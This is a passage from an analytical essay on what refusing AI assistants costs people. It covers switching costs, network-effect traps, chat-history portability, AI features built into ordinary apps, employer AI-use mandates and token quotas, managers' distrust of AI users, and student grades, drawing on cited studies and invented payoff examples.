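A right to refuse AI can be worthless if colleagues who use it set the expected pace. Suppose the firm lets the worker process claims by hand, and she completes 30 a day while her colleagues complete 60 with the assistant. The law can stop the firm from penalising her for working by hand, but she is still slower, so she comes last in every performance review. If the firm lowers her target, it pays her the same wage for half the output.

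One person's refusal also doesn't bind anyone else. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) describes job seekers who chose not to use AI because they preferred that employers not screen them with it, but employers could still do so. According to the study, sighted people who refuse these tools keep full access to application systems, whereas blind people may be rejecting tools that were never fully accessible to them. A right to refuse would be worth much less to them than an application system they can use.

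The objection is weaker for public services. A claimant's entitlement doesn't shrink when others use the assistant, although the office may become less willing to keep a counter open. So the case for a legal right to an alternative is stronger against the housing office than against the refund firm.

### What a usable alternative would look like

Refusal can support calibration only if people know they can refuse. The office could mention the paper form on the assistant's opening screen and in every decision letter. Claimants who find out about the form only after the assistant has made a mistake can't use it to avoid that mistake.

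The alternative also must not be much slower or more expensive. The 2026 article by Kużelewska and colleagues says that essential private services should offer non-digital access without extra fees or delays, and that public services should let people choose between going online, phoning and visiting in person. Small differences are tolerable. In the payoff model, the paper form loses its value to the claimant only when using it takes 60 or more points off her payoff.

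Comparable quality means the staff member at the counter can correct a record and make a decision. If the staff member can only type the claimant's questions into the same assistant and read out the answers, the claimant still has no alternative to the assistant. Auditors could test this by submitting similar cases at the counter and through the assistant, then comparing error rates and waiting times.

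Finally, people shouldn't be penalized for refusing to use the assistant. The office shouldn't treat a paper application as a sign of fraud, and the firm shouldn't count a worker's manual claims against her if they are accurate and she completes a reasonable number. Both should also let people refuse the assistant for one task and use it for the next, since it may handle changes of address well even if it handles appeals badly.

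The consumer already formally meets most of these conditions. No employer or public office requires her to use her assistant, and she could delete it without breaking any rule, but she would lose years of stored history.

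## How hard it is to leave AI assistants

A consumer may find it too hard to leave an AI assistant because she would lose her stored history. If leaving is easy, "rely on it as much as it deserves" is good advice for most private users, and the people who can't follow it are mainly those whose employer or a public office leaves them no real choice. Many more people are in that position if markets alone make leaving hard.

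Economists describe two forces that could make AI assistants hard to leave. A switching cost falls on a person who moves from one product to a rival, so it can keep her with a particular assistant. A network effect depends on how many other people use a product, and it can push her to use an assistant when she would rather use none.

### What switching costs do

Paul Klemperer developed much of the theory of switching costs in the 1980s and 1990s. The costs he described include the trouble of closing one account and opening another, the effort of learning a new product, and costs that sellers create on purpose, such as loyalty points that a customer forfeits by leaving. These costs give a seller a reason to charge existing customers more, because they will put up with a lot before leaving, and a conflicting reason to offer newcomers a bargain in the hope of keeping them. Competition for newcomers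 can give customers back some of what they lose later, as Joseph Farrell and Klemperer noted in a 2007 survey of the field, but it doesn't ensure that they end up with the better product.

*From Distorted Mirrors to Sovereign Reflections* (2026) gives an invented example. Michael wants to leave a large music-streaming service for a start-up that pays artists more fairly and would save him €3 a month. European data protection law entitles him to a file of his listening history, but the start-up can't turn a list of song titles into the taste profile his current service has built. He would have to spend hours teaching the new service what he likes, and he wonders if the saving is worth it.

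The consumer faces a similar choice. Suppose a rival assistant is better for her by 3 points a month, she expects to use it for 24 months, and moving would set her back 100 points in lost history and retraining. She would gain 3 × 24 = 72 points and lose 100, so she should stay, even though she knows the rival is better. Her vendor could make its assistant worse by another point a month, perhaps by adding advertisements, and she should still stay, because she would gain only 4 × 24 = 96 points by moving.

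When switching is harder, it is also less useful to know which assistant is better. Suppose she thinks the rival is equally likely to be 3 points a month better or 3 points a month worse. If she lost nothing by switching, finding out would be worth 36 points on average, because half the time she would switch and gain 72. If she lost 40 points by switching, finding out would be worth 16. If she lost 100, finding out would be worth nothing, because she would stay whatever she learned.

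When an assistant keeps a record of its user, the loss from leaving may also grow with use. If it grows by 5 points a month, someone who hears about the rival after a year should accept the loss of 60 points and move, but someone who hears about it after 15 months should stay, because she would lose 75.

### What other people's choices do

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro (1985) analysed products that become more valuable as more people use them. Each new telephone subscriber gives the others another person to call, and a popular computer attracts more software. Buyers have to guess which network will grow, so a product can succeed largely because people expected it to.

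W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed how chance can decide which of two competing technologies wins. In his model, two kinds of buyer arrive in random order, and each kind prefers a different technology. Every purchase makes the chosen technology a little more attractive to later buyers. After a lucky early run, one technology, possibly the worse of the two, gets so far ahead that everyone picks it, including people who would otherwise have preferred the other.

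*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) applies the idea of lock-in to the more than one billion keyboards in use. Training materials, documentation, hiring criteria and habit all reinforce typing, which slows any move to dictating to an AI. The paper predicts that lock-in will delay this move but not prevent it, assuming voice systems become clearly better. For now, lock-in helps people who don't want to use AI, because many offices still run on tools that work without it. If offices rebuild their routines around assistants, lock-in will start to work against these people.

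Models of network effects usually assume that a person who stays out of the network neither gains nor loses from it. Refusing AI may be different. Suppose using it is worth −5 points to each person, perhaps because it makes their work duller, and refusing it is worth −20 times the share of other people who use it:

| Share of others who use AI | Value of using it | Value of refusing it | Better choice |
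|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5 | 0 | Refuse |
| 20% | −5 | −4 | Refuse |
| 25% | −5 | −5 | Either |
| 50% | −5 | −10 | Use |
| 100% | −5 | −20 | Use |

Once more than a quarter of people use AI, each person does better by using it, and everyone who starts makes refusing worse for the rest. They all end up at −5, though they would all be at 0 if nobody used it. Anyone who stopped alone would drop to −20, so people can get back to 0 only if more than three-quarters of them stop together.

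A minority of enthusiasts can lead everyone else to use AI. If 30% of people enjoy using it and would do so whatever others did, everyone else loses at least 6 points by refusing, so they start using it too. The enthusiasts gain in this version, and a ban would hurt them. In a small group, a few people are enough. A student who compares herself only with the nine others in her seminar should refuse AI until three of them use it.

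### The social media experiments

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for such a trap in online experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, who had real money at stake. They first found out how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. Then they asked how much she would need if they were also paying the other participating students at her university to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether she would prefer to have all the participants' accounts deactivated, including her own, and how much she would pay for that or need to be paid to accept it. They told students that the mass deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up.

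| Average for users of the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to deactivate alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment wanted if the others were paid to deactivate too | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would pay to have everyone deactivated | $28 | $10 |
| Share of active users who valued the platform's existence negatively | 64% | 48% |

The invented example has the same pattern. When everyone uses AI, each person would need at least 15 points in compensation to stop while the others continued, since she would fall from −5 to −20. Yet she would sacrifice up to 5 points for a world in which nobody used it. An economist who looked only at the first figure would wrongly conclude that AI was making her better off.

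To test whether the students simply disliked technology companies or disapproved of other people's screen time, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with navigation apps, which isolate non-users much less. Students put a large positive value on the existence of those apps. When the researchers asked why people stayed on platforms they would rather see disappear, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

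On average, the students thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had about a 45% chance of happening. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even more negatively, so doubt probably didn't create the result. College students may depend on these platforms more than other people do, and a four-week break can't show how users would adapt over a year. The dollar figures are from the 2023 draft. Bursztyn and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion in the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025.

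It isn't clear how far the result applies to AI assistants. A person who gives up ChatGPT can still message her friends. When the consumer asks her assistant about a rash, her neighbours are no worse off, so this use resembles the navigation app. Using it to polish a job application is more like the trap, because her better application makes everyone else's look worse. Bursztyn and colleagues also found hints of a trap in luxury goods, where buyers compete for position. In response to a hypothetical survey question, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves said they would prefer a world without any of those brands.

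Refusing an AI assistant can also become harder because the alternative gets worse. In the model in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2025), people choose between a generative AI system and a forum where humans answer questions, and the forum becomes more useful as more people use it. If the AI's owner trains it in the way that earns the most revenue, users can end up worse off than if they had only the forum. The title refers to a traffic paradox in which opening a new road can slow every driver down. The paper proves that such a loss is possible, but doesn't show that it has happened. Someone who refuses AI could suffer this loss even if nobody looked down on her or competed with her, much as a claimant could lose the housing office counter because it becomes too expensive to run as others move online.

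Researchers could test which kind of product an AI assistant is by asking students how much they would have to be paid to give up all AI assistants for a month, first alone and then along with everyone on their course. If the two amounts were similar, other people's use would have little effect on how hard assistants are to give up.

### How many assistants people use

The evidence on switching costs is more direct, and at first suggests they are low. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed AI users in late 2025 about seven assistants, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Of the 237 people in its main sample, 170 gave complete answers. Only 17.6% of those 170 had used a single assistant in the past six months, and 52.9% had used three or more. Economists call using several competing products multi-homing. It tends to weaken lock-in because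 someone who already uses two products can easily shift more work to either.

Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, since a user can open another assistant in a new browser tab. But they inferred this from the number of assistants people used and didn't measure how hard it was to switch. They also recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. About 80% of their respondents used AI daily or almost daily, and 28% were software developers. These people are probably more willing than most to try new tools and better at moving files between them.

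Some of their other findings suggest inertia. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 among those who had come to it from another assistant. The first group may have formed a habit early, or many in the second group may already have had a favourite and kept ChatGPT as a spare. Among the 45 Claude users who rated it, those who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude, so some people may use several assistants because they are still looking for a better one.

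*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), a larger study, distinguishes trying an assistant from depending on it. Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults in June 2026, all of whom had used an assistant in the past month. Four in five had tried a second one, close to the figure from Awan and colleagues. But when asked to name their main assistant for each of up to six kinds of task, such as coding, work and personal advice, only about 43% named more than one.

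| | Awan and colleagues | Zou |
|---|---|---|
| People | 237, of whom 170 gave complete data on the number of assistants | 1,999 |
| Recruitment | Online technology communities and professional networks | A paid online panel, weighted to match American AI users |
| Had used or tried at least two assistants | 82.4% | About 80% |
| Had different main assistants for different tasks | Not measured | About 43% |

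The other 57% aren't necessarily stuck. Someone may try Gemini, decide she prefers ChatGPT and use ChatGPT for everything. Zou also didn't count people who prefer one assistant for every task but regularly check its answers with a second.

Multi-homing also doesn't prove that a person is free to leave. Suppose half of the rival's advantage in the earlier example comes from tasks that don't depend on the consumer's history, such as translating a menu. She could use the rival for those and gain 1.5 × 24 = 36 points, less perhaps 10 for setting it up. Both surveys would count her as using two assistants. But it would still not be worth it for her to move her questions about her health or money, where a bad assistant may be able to hurt her most.

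Zou's results suggest that trying an assistant changes what people think of it, which would matter for calibration. Of the people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among the three providers they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. Perhaps users came to trust it through experience, or perhaps people who already trusted it were more likely to sign up. We can't tell which from a survey taken at one time, and neither group's trust necessarily matches how good the assistant is. About 60% of users didn't know if their assistant's developer trained its models on their conversations, so they could hardly choose between assistants on that basis, however easy it was to switch.

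Competition may still restrain vendors even if most customers stay. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Thirty would keep their plan, 15 would choose a cheaper one, 14 would move to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools altogether. People often overstate what they would do, but a vendor that expected to lose even half of the customers who said they would leave would hesitate to raise the price that much.

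### What happens to the stored history

Consumers who switch assistants worry mainly about losing their conversations and what the assistant remembers about them, and vendors have made both easier to move. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that most major chatbots let people download their conversations. Google and Meta accept chat files from other services, and Claude accepts a summary of what another assistant remembered. *Here's How To Switch From ChatGPT To Claude Without Losing Any Information* (Shanklin, 2026) describes the move as simple for people who know where to look.

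Her file should be more useful than Michael's. The start-up couldn't reconstruct his taste from song titles, but another assistant can read a transcript where she describes her illnesses and plans. It may treat the material differently, though, and it might not know which old plans she has dropped, or that she likes short answers, unless the summary says so.

Moving the text can itself cost money for developers who pay for each use. After processing a long text, a provider can keep some of the results in a cache, a temporary store, and charge much less when the developer sends the same text again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) tested what a developer would pay to move the same history to a new provider. With 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), the new provider charged about 26 times as much as the old one, which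 had the history in its cache. But that was 44% less than the old provider charged without the cache. Switching meant losing a discount, and the developer could get a similar one from the new provider after sending the history once. The tests compared only two models, and a consumer with a monthly subscription wouldn't see these charges.

The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that promotes data portability, is less satisfied with the progress so far, which its *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) calls "inconsistent and very incomplete". Chat histories are fairly easy to deal with because people know where the provider stores them. The information that adapts an AI agent to its user can be much richer, and it is less clear where it is stored or what a complete copy would contain. Six months earlier, the group's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) had welcomed new tools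 but warned that companies might again use people's data to trap them. *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) adds that services often don't trust each other enough to exchange data, even where the law gives users a right to move it.

A transfer also gives a second company the whole record. Most import tools don't make it easy to leave out conversations about a health scare or a family quarrel. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has released a free program called Selective Memory that flags sensitive conversations in an exported file for the user to remove. It runs on the user's own computer, but requires installing the programming language Python and reviewing the conversations one at a time. Its makers present it as a demonstration for AI companies to copy.

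Some writers think memory will make AI assistants much harder to leave than any earlier product. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue that a person who lets an assistant remember her commitments and preferences comes to depend on it for access to her own past. If she can't take the assistant's record with her, she loses it when she leaves. They expect the loss to be emotional as well as practical when the record includes personal matters such as relationship troubles. They also think the difficulty of leaving would help the leading firms keep their position, unless the law lets people transfer their history.

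Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, calls this "Network Effect 2.0" and suggests that an assistant's value to its user rises faster and faster as its memory deepens. The effect is a growing switching cost, like the one that rose by 5 points a month, and the name is misleading because the effect doesn't depend on how many people use the assistant. Brcic bases the accelerating growth on rules of thumb about the number of possible connections in a network, and there is little reason to expect one person's memories to follow them. The tenth year of records may add much less than the first, and some of what an assistant remembers goes out of date.

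Dorri and Zwick offer propositions for others to test, and Brcic lists ways to measure how hard it is to switch assistants, such as how long a new one takes to become as useful as the old one. Neither paper includes any measurements. Researchers could test this fairly easily by moving some long-term users to a rival assistant with their history and others without it, then comparing how well they do the same tasks over the following weeks.

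### AI agents that do the moving

AI could also make leaving easier. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that people stay with a bank or payroll provider in large part because switching involves tedious work, such as copying records, updating payments and checking that nothing is missing. An AI agent could do all of this, and could run the old and new systems side by side until the new one worked. They expect this to push the effort of switching towards zero wherever it consists of such work. Agents could also make multi-homing easier by posting to several networks at once and gathering the replies in one place.

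They think two kinds of lock-in would survive. One is information that a user can't export, such as a history of interactions that makes a product work better for her. The other is the need to coordinate with other people. An agent can copy her contacts to a new network but can't make her friends join it. The first kind describes consumer assistants quite well. If they are right, agents will make many other services easier to leave before they do the same for assistants.

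Catalini and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and companies may resist. A platform can block automated visitors or require proof that a human is present, and the researchers expect disputes about whether an agent that logs in for its user counts as the user. They say less about who supplies the agent. A vendor gains from an agent that helps customers switch to its product, but not from one that helps them leave. A consumer who asks her current assistant to find her a better one is therefore relying on it for a task where its maker's interests conflict with hers. An agent from an independent supplier would avoid this conflict, though she would need a way to judge that agent too.

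### Moving to another assistant and using none

This evidence suggests that most people can easily try a rival assistant, and that many already use two or more. Switching is probably harder for long-term users, but nobody has shown how much harder. Easy switching puts pressure on vendors and lets the consumer act on an accurate belief about which assistant is better. In the first example, a good import tool that cut her switching cost from 100 points to 40 would be enough for her to leave.

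Being able to switch assistants easily would not help people in the second example. Suppose there are ten equally good assistants and anyone can move between them for free. Using any of them is still worth −5, and refusing them all when everyone else uses one is still worth −20. The students in the social media experiments could switch between TikTok and Instagram with a tap, yet many felt unable to give them up. Competition could even make refusal harder. If it leads to better and cheaper assistants, more people will use them, and anyone who still refuses will have more people to keep up with.

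Surveys of AI users can't show whether AI use is effectively compulsory, because they leave out the people who refused successfully. Everyone in Zou's sample, for example, had used an assistant in the past month. The survey did find that some users decline AI for particular tasks. They most often cited distrust when declining it for companionship, concern about data for personal advice, and a preference for doing the work themselves for creative tasks. At least for these private purposes, many people can still refuse. That may not hold when an employer applies pressure, and only 28% of paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot were personal purchases.

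People may also use AI because it appears in software they chose for another reason. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) reports 90 examples from 53 programs and apps that did not begin as AI products, collected over four months starting in September 2024. The fitness app Strava added AI comments to people's workouts without a way to turn them off. Snapchat pinned its assistant above users' conversations with their friends and didn't let them remove it. In the note-taking program Notion, users could open the AI by accident when they pressed the space bar, and they could "ignore" an AI summary field but not delete it as they could other fields. Google Play let people turn off an AI feature only temporarily.

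Beignon and colleagues took many of the examples from software they use and found others through friends, social media and an open call. They say the collection isn't representative, and they don't report how common each design is. Companies may have changed some of these features since. The examples also can't show how many people used AI because of these designs. All three researchers object to the spread of generative AI on environmental grounds, which probably affected what they noticed, but readers can check most of the examples by opening the apps.

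Such designs may help explain why about 20% of respondents in Zou's survey had used Meta AI in the past month, but only 0.6% relied on it as their main assistant. Meta has built it into WhatsApp, where the search bar for finding messages can also send questions to the AI. Some of those users may have been looking for a message, so the 20% figure, like the refund firm's log, is weak evidence that people trust the assistant.

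Most of these features are easy to avoid, since scrolling past an AI answer takes a second. They are closer to a nuisance than to the 70-point exclusion cost in the earlier payoff model. They become more serious if a company removes the older way of doing the task, or raises everyone's price to fund AI that some customers don't want. Beignon and colleagues note that in January 2025 Microsoft announced price increases of 43% for personal and 30% for family subscriptions to its office software, and they regard AI as an excuse for such increases.

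Easy switching can help a person who wants no AI in this one situation, provided that someone sells software without it. She needs to be able to leave ordinary programs, such as her word processor or search engine, and being able to export data from a chatbot doesn't help with that. She also needs some assurance that the replacement won't add AI later, because a company that runs its software online can quickly change it for every customer. Beignon and colleagues had this problem while writing their paper, when their online editor began to offer AI suggestions. They could dismiss the suggestions, but they didn't know how long they would be able to, or whether another editor would soon add them too.

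## What workers and students lose by refusing

An employee usually has to work with the software her employer chose, whereas a consumer who dislikes the AI in her word processor can at least look for another. Some employers now make an employee's promotion, pay or job depend on using AI.

### Four kinds of mandate

Employers' rules differ in what they ask for and in what happens to people who ignore them:

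| Kind of rule | Example | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Required training | Citigroup told most of its staff in 2025 to take a course in writing prompts | Unclear |
| Required use | Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, gave its engineers until the end of the week to sign up for AI coding tools | Dismissal, for those without a good excuse |
| Usage quota | An internet company in Shenzhen wants AI to generate more than 80% of each programmer's code | Possibly a worse quarterly appraisal |
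| Use counted in appraisal or promotion | Accenture, a consulting firm, tracks how often some senior staff log in to its AI tools | No promotion to leadership |

A harsh penalty doesn't always go with a demanding rule. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had fired engineers who didn't sign up for AI tools. But he had told staff they didn't have to use the tools every day yet, so an engineer who thought them useless could have kept her job by opening an account. The Shenzhen quota has a milder penalty but is much harder to meet through nominal use, because it applies to the finished code. The Chinese business site Huxiu describes it in *How Many Big-Tech Workers Are Being Forced to Use AI?* (2026, in Chinese). Software there labels each piece of code as AI-written or handwritten, and programmers regularly complain that it has labelled AI-written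 code as handwritten.

Accenture's rule is more like Coinbase's. The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026) reports that the firm began collecting weekly log-ins for some senior employees in February. According to an internal email, promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI. The policy exempts staff in 12 European countries, among others. A manager could log in on Monday morning to be counted and then work without the tools. Some may be tempted to do this, since two people familiar with the policy criticised the tools' usefulness and called some of them "broken slop generators". Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, had already said that the firm would "exit" people who couldn't adapt to AI.

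*Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that KPMG and the doorbell-camera company Ring also link AI use to advancement or pay. Shopify did so earlier, in an April 2025 memo from its chief executive, Tobi Lütke. He called AI use a baseline expectation and said the company would add questions about it to performance reviews. Teams that wanted more staff first had to show why AI couldn't do the work. Lütke told employees they were welcome to try opting out of learning to use AI, but he didn't expect that to work.

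Landymore (2026) reports in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Meta also counted AI use in performance reviews. Some of its employees built a leaderboard of the 250 colleagues who used the most tokens. Huxiu reports that the top user consumed 281 billion tokens in 30 days. Anyone can reach such a total by leaving an AI agent running.

Other executives have issued warnings without setting a rule. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's work on large AI models, said publicly that team members who had fewer than 100 AI conversations a day could resign. The Star's *Companies push employees to use AI* (2026) quotes a memo from the head of the freelance marketplace Fiverr telling staff that "AI is coming for your jobs". Employees can't easily tell how serious such remarks are, and may comply to be safe.

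Complying has drawbacks too, and it doesn't guarantee anyone's job. Huxiu interviewed an animator whose employer required AI to generate at least 40% of her images each month and doubled her workload to 18 animated stickers a week. She had to generate 50 or 60 images to get one she could publish. Her boss walked round every afternoon and criticised anyone who wasn't using AI. She lost her job in April, shortly after training an assistant to draw the characters she was responsible for. Programmers at some small Chinese firms pay for their own AI tokens, which can cost 1,000 yuan (roughly $140) a month.

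### How many workers use AI often

These cases come almost entirely from technology and consulting, so they are weak evidence about the average employer. The best broad evidence is in *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), which analysed a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees from 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Over that period, the share who used AI at work several times a week or more rose from under 10% to just over 27%. Another 21% used it occasionally, so about half used it less than that or never.

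| Group, around the start of 2026 | Share who use AI frequently |
|---|---|
| Technology and mathematics | about 60% |
| Hospitality, travel and food | 15% |
| Senior leaders | low 40s |
| Staff without management duties | low 20s |
| Earning $180,000 or more | nearly 46% |
| Earning under $48,000 | about 19% |

Gallup didn't ask these employees whether they were under a mandate, but its figures suggest that rules requiring frequent use cover at most about 27% of the American workforce, assuming everyone under such a rule obeys it. The true share is probably far lower, because many frequent users presumably like the tools. Rules that require only training or an occasional log-in could cover more people.

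Two other findings suggest that strict mandates are unusual. Only 26% of employees strongly agreed that their employer had communicated a clear AI strategy, and a firm that hasn't done so is unlikely to be enforcing a quota. Most of the growth in frequent use since 2024 has come from occasional users who began to use AI more, whereas a wave of strict mandates would probably have made more non-users start.

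AI use has continued to rise, at least among leaders. In the second quarter of 2026, 51% of leaders used AI frequently, according to Gallup. Appraisers who use AI much more than the workers they appraise may come to see refusal as odd, even where no rule forbids it.

### Why employers retreated from quotas

In June 2026 several of the companies that had pushed AI use hardest began to limit it. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon scrapped a leaderboard of its own and that Meta, Uber and AT&T capped employees' use, with Uber's limit set at $1,500 per employee a month. IT Brew's *Is the tokenmaxxing era over?* reports that Walmart introduced caps after use of its internal coding platform "skyrocketed". According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*, Microsoft also set budget limits and told engineers that it wasn't trying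 to maximise AI use, though it still wanted to be an "AI-first" company.

Employers limited AI use mainly because of its cost. O'Brien (2026), in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, found that employers' bills were rising without a similar rise in productivity. A senior Uber executive said much the same shortly before the cap, and Landymore mentions one employee elsewhere who spent more than $150,000 on tokens in a month. Employers also noticed that rewarding use had encouraged waste. Transport Topics' *Companies Dial Back AI Use After Earlier Push to Experiment* reports that Amazon closed its leaderboard partly to stop staff from running up tokens for show. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a medical-device company halved its monthly quota of 200 queries after finding signs that employees were gaming it.

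Staff doubts about the tools are not among these reasons, and the retreat does little for someone who wants to refuse them, because she needs her employer to remove the minimum usage requirement, and a spending cap only sets a maximum. Suppose the refund firm requires 50 queries a week and then caps the worker's spending at £20 a month. She still has to make her 50 queries, perhaps with a cheaper model that makes more mistakes, and what she learned about the old model's errors may no longer apply.

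Closing a leaderboard relieves some of the pressure, and a few people in the industry now favour leaving the choice to staff. Hassan El Mghari, a developer at the start-up Together AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was better to let employees use AI "when and however much they need to". But the pressure could return if prices fall. The same article reports that cheap Chinese models already let enthusiasts use as many tokens as they like. In a survey that the consulting firm BCG published in January, 94% of senior executives planned to keep investing in AI even if it didn't pay off in 2026.

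### The penalty for using AI

A worker may also lose something by agreeing to use AI. Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker published six studies in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026 on how supervisors treat people who use AI. Dolan (2026) explains the design in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*.

The researchers first paid people to write a social media post and report how many minutes it took. Detection software then classified each post as the writer's own work, AI-generated or plagiarised. In the first study, 392 experienced managers learned the classification but never saw the post, so its quality couldn't affect them. Each manager decided whether to rely on the writer's reported time or pay to verify it. Managers earned $1.50 for relying on an honest report, nothing for relying on an exaggerated one, and $1.00 for verifying.

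| What the manager learned about the post | Predicted probability of relying on the reported time |
|---|---|
| The writer wrote it | 68% |
| AI generated it | 24% |
| The writer plagiarised it | 11% |

A modest difference in managers' beliefs can produce a large difference in their behaviour, so these percentages don't mean that managers thought three-quarters of AI users were lying. With these payoffs, a manager who cares only about her own earnings should rely on a report if she thinks it has more than a two-thirds chance of being honest, since 2/3 × $1.50 = $1.00. If every such manager put that chance at 70% for people who wrote their own posts and 60% for AI users, all of them would rely on the first group and none on the second.

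The managers may also have had a good reason to be wary. Someone who generates a post in one minute can exaggerate her working time by more than someone who spent fifteen minutes writing, and could earn more by doing so. A supervisor can doubt an AI user's timesheet without doubting her honesty about anything else. But the gap also appeared in ordinary survey questions about trust. It remained when the researchers controlled for how competent and professional the managers thought the writers were, and among supervisors who used AI themselves.

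In the sixth study, researchers asked academic supervisors about real work by their graduate students instead of using a game, according to Blizovsky (2026), in *Using AI at Work Damages Managers' Trust* (in Hebrew). Blizovsky reports that permission to use AI didn't remove the penalty. Only explicit encouragement weakened it enough that it was no longer statistically significant, and even then a penalty too small for the study to detect may have remained. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, overstates the result by presenting the loss of trust as applying even where employers encourage AI.

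How much a worker loses by refusing AI depends partly on what her employer has said about it. If the firm merely allows AI, she may lose her supervisor's trust by using it openly, so refusing may protect her. If the firm encourages it, supervisors have less reason to see AI use as laziness, but they may start to hold refusal against her. A mandate could therefore shift the penalty from workers who use AI to those who refuse. A worker is worst off when her company tracks AI use and her manager looks down on it.

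Some workers respond by misreporting what they did. Meyers and colleagues worry that the penalty will lead people to hide their use of AI. Research by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers finds that mistrust of an organisation discourages staff from disclosing it, according to USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?*. Huxiu describes employees at some Chinese firms who write a proposal themselves but say AI generated it, because otherwise their manager won't approve it. Both habits make it harder for a firm to learn where its assistant fails. If the refund worker hides that the assistant drafted a wrong decision, the firm will attribute the mistake to her, and her colleagues won't know to watch for it.

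Refusing AI doesn't guarantee that a worker will avoid the penalty for using it. The managers in the experiment reacted to a label from detection software, which can mistake a worker's own writing for AI output.

### What opting out costs a student

Some universities have begun to require undergraduates to learn to use AI. Ohio State University announced in June 2025 that every undergraduate from the class of 2029 onwards would graduate fluent in AI and its uses in their field. In December 2025, Purdue University's trustees made "AI working competency" a graduation requirement for undergraduates who enter from autumn 2026, with standards that vary by discipline. Individual teachers can also set rules, as Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School did in 2023 when he told his students that he expected them to use AI and that some assignments would require it.

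Other universities have provided an assistant without requiring anyone to use it. In 2025 California State University arranged access to a version of ChatGPT for more than 460,000 students. This removes the disadvantage for students who couldn't afford a subscription, but it also lets lecturers more easily set work that assumes everyone has access.

How much a student loses by refusing to use AI depends on the rule she faces. If a course gives 10% of its marks for an exercise with a chatbot and offers no alternative, she can get at most 90%. If her university requires competence with AI for graduation, she could in principle pass all her other courses and still not get her degree. Her loss also depends on how the university tests that competence. A test that asked her to find the errors in an assistant's answer would teach her something about calibration, and she could pass it while refusing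 to use AI for the rest of her work.

Even when AI is optional, a student who refuses it is compared with classmates who use it. A Higher Education Policy Institute survey of 1,041 British undergraduates, published in February 2025, found that 88% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Many used it to explain concepts or summarise articles, so the figure doesn't mean that AI wrote their essays.

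In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, randomly giving some of them an assistant based on GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with a standard chat interface scored 48% higher than the control group on the practice problems, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI.

Whether refusing would lower a student's grade therefore depends on how the school weights coursework and exams. Suppose a student would get the same mark on both without AI, and that the effects from the experiment apply to her. If coursework counts for a share *w* of the grade, using AI multiplies her overall mark by 1.48*w* + 0.83(1 − *w*), which raises it only if *w* is above about 26%. She would get a higher grade by refusing if the exam counted for 80%, but a lower one in a course that relies on coursework,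 even though she would learn more. A version of the assistant that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm on the exam, so these numbers apply to one kind of tool, which is now old.

### Estimating the cost of refusal

Almost nobody has directly measured how refusing AI affects a person's wage, promotion prospects or grades. Most figures compare people who use AI with people who don't, and the two groups differ in many other ways. In the Gallup panel, high earners were more than twice as likely as low earners to use AI frequently. AI may have helped them earn more, but well-paid jobs also tend to involve the kind of desk work that AI can do.

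An invented example shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Take 100 software staff, 60 of whom use AI frequently, and 100 hotel staff, 15 of whom do. These proportions match the panel's. Suppose that 15% of the software staff and 5% of the hotel staff get promoted each year, whether or not they use AI:

| | Frequent users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Software staff promoted | 9 of 60 | 6 of 40 |
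| Hotel staff promoted (expected) | 0.75 of 15 | 4.25 of 85 |
| Overall promotion rate | 13% | 8.2% |

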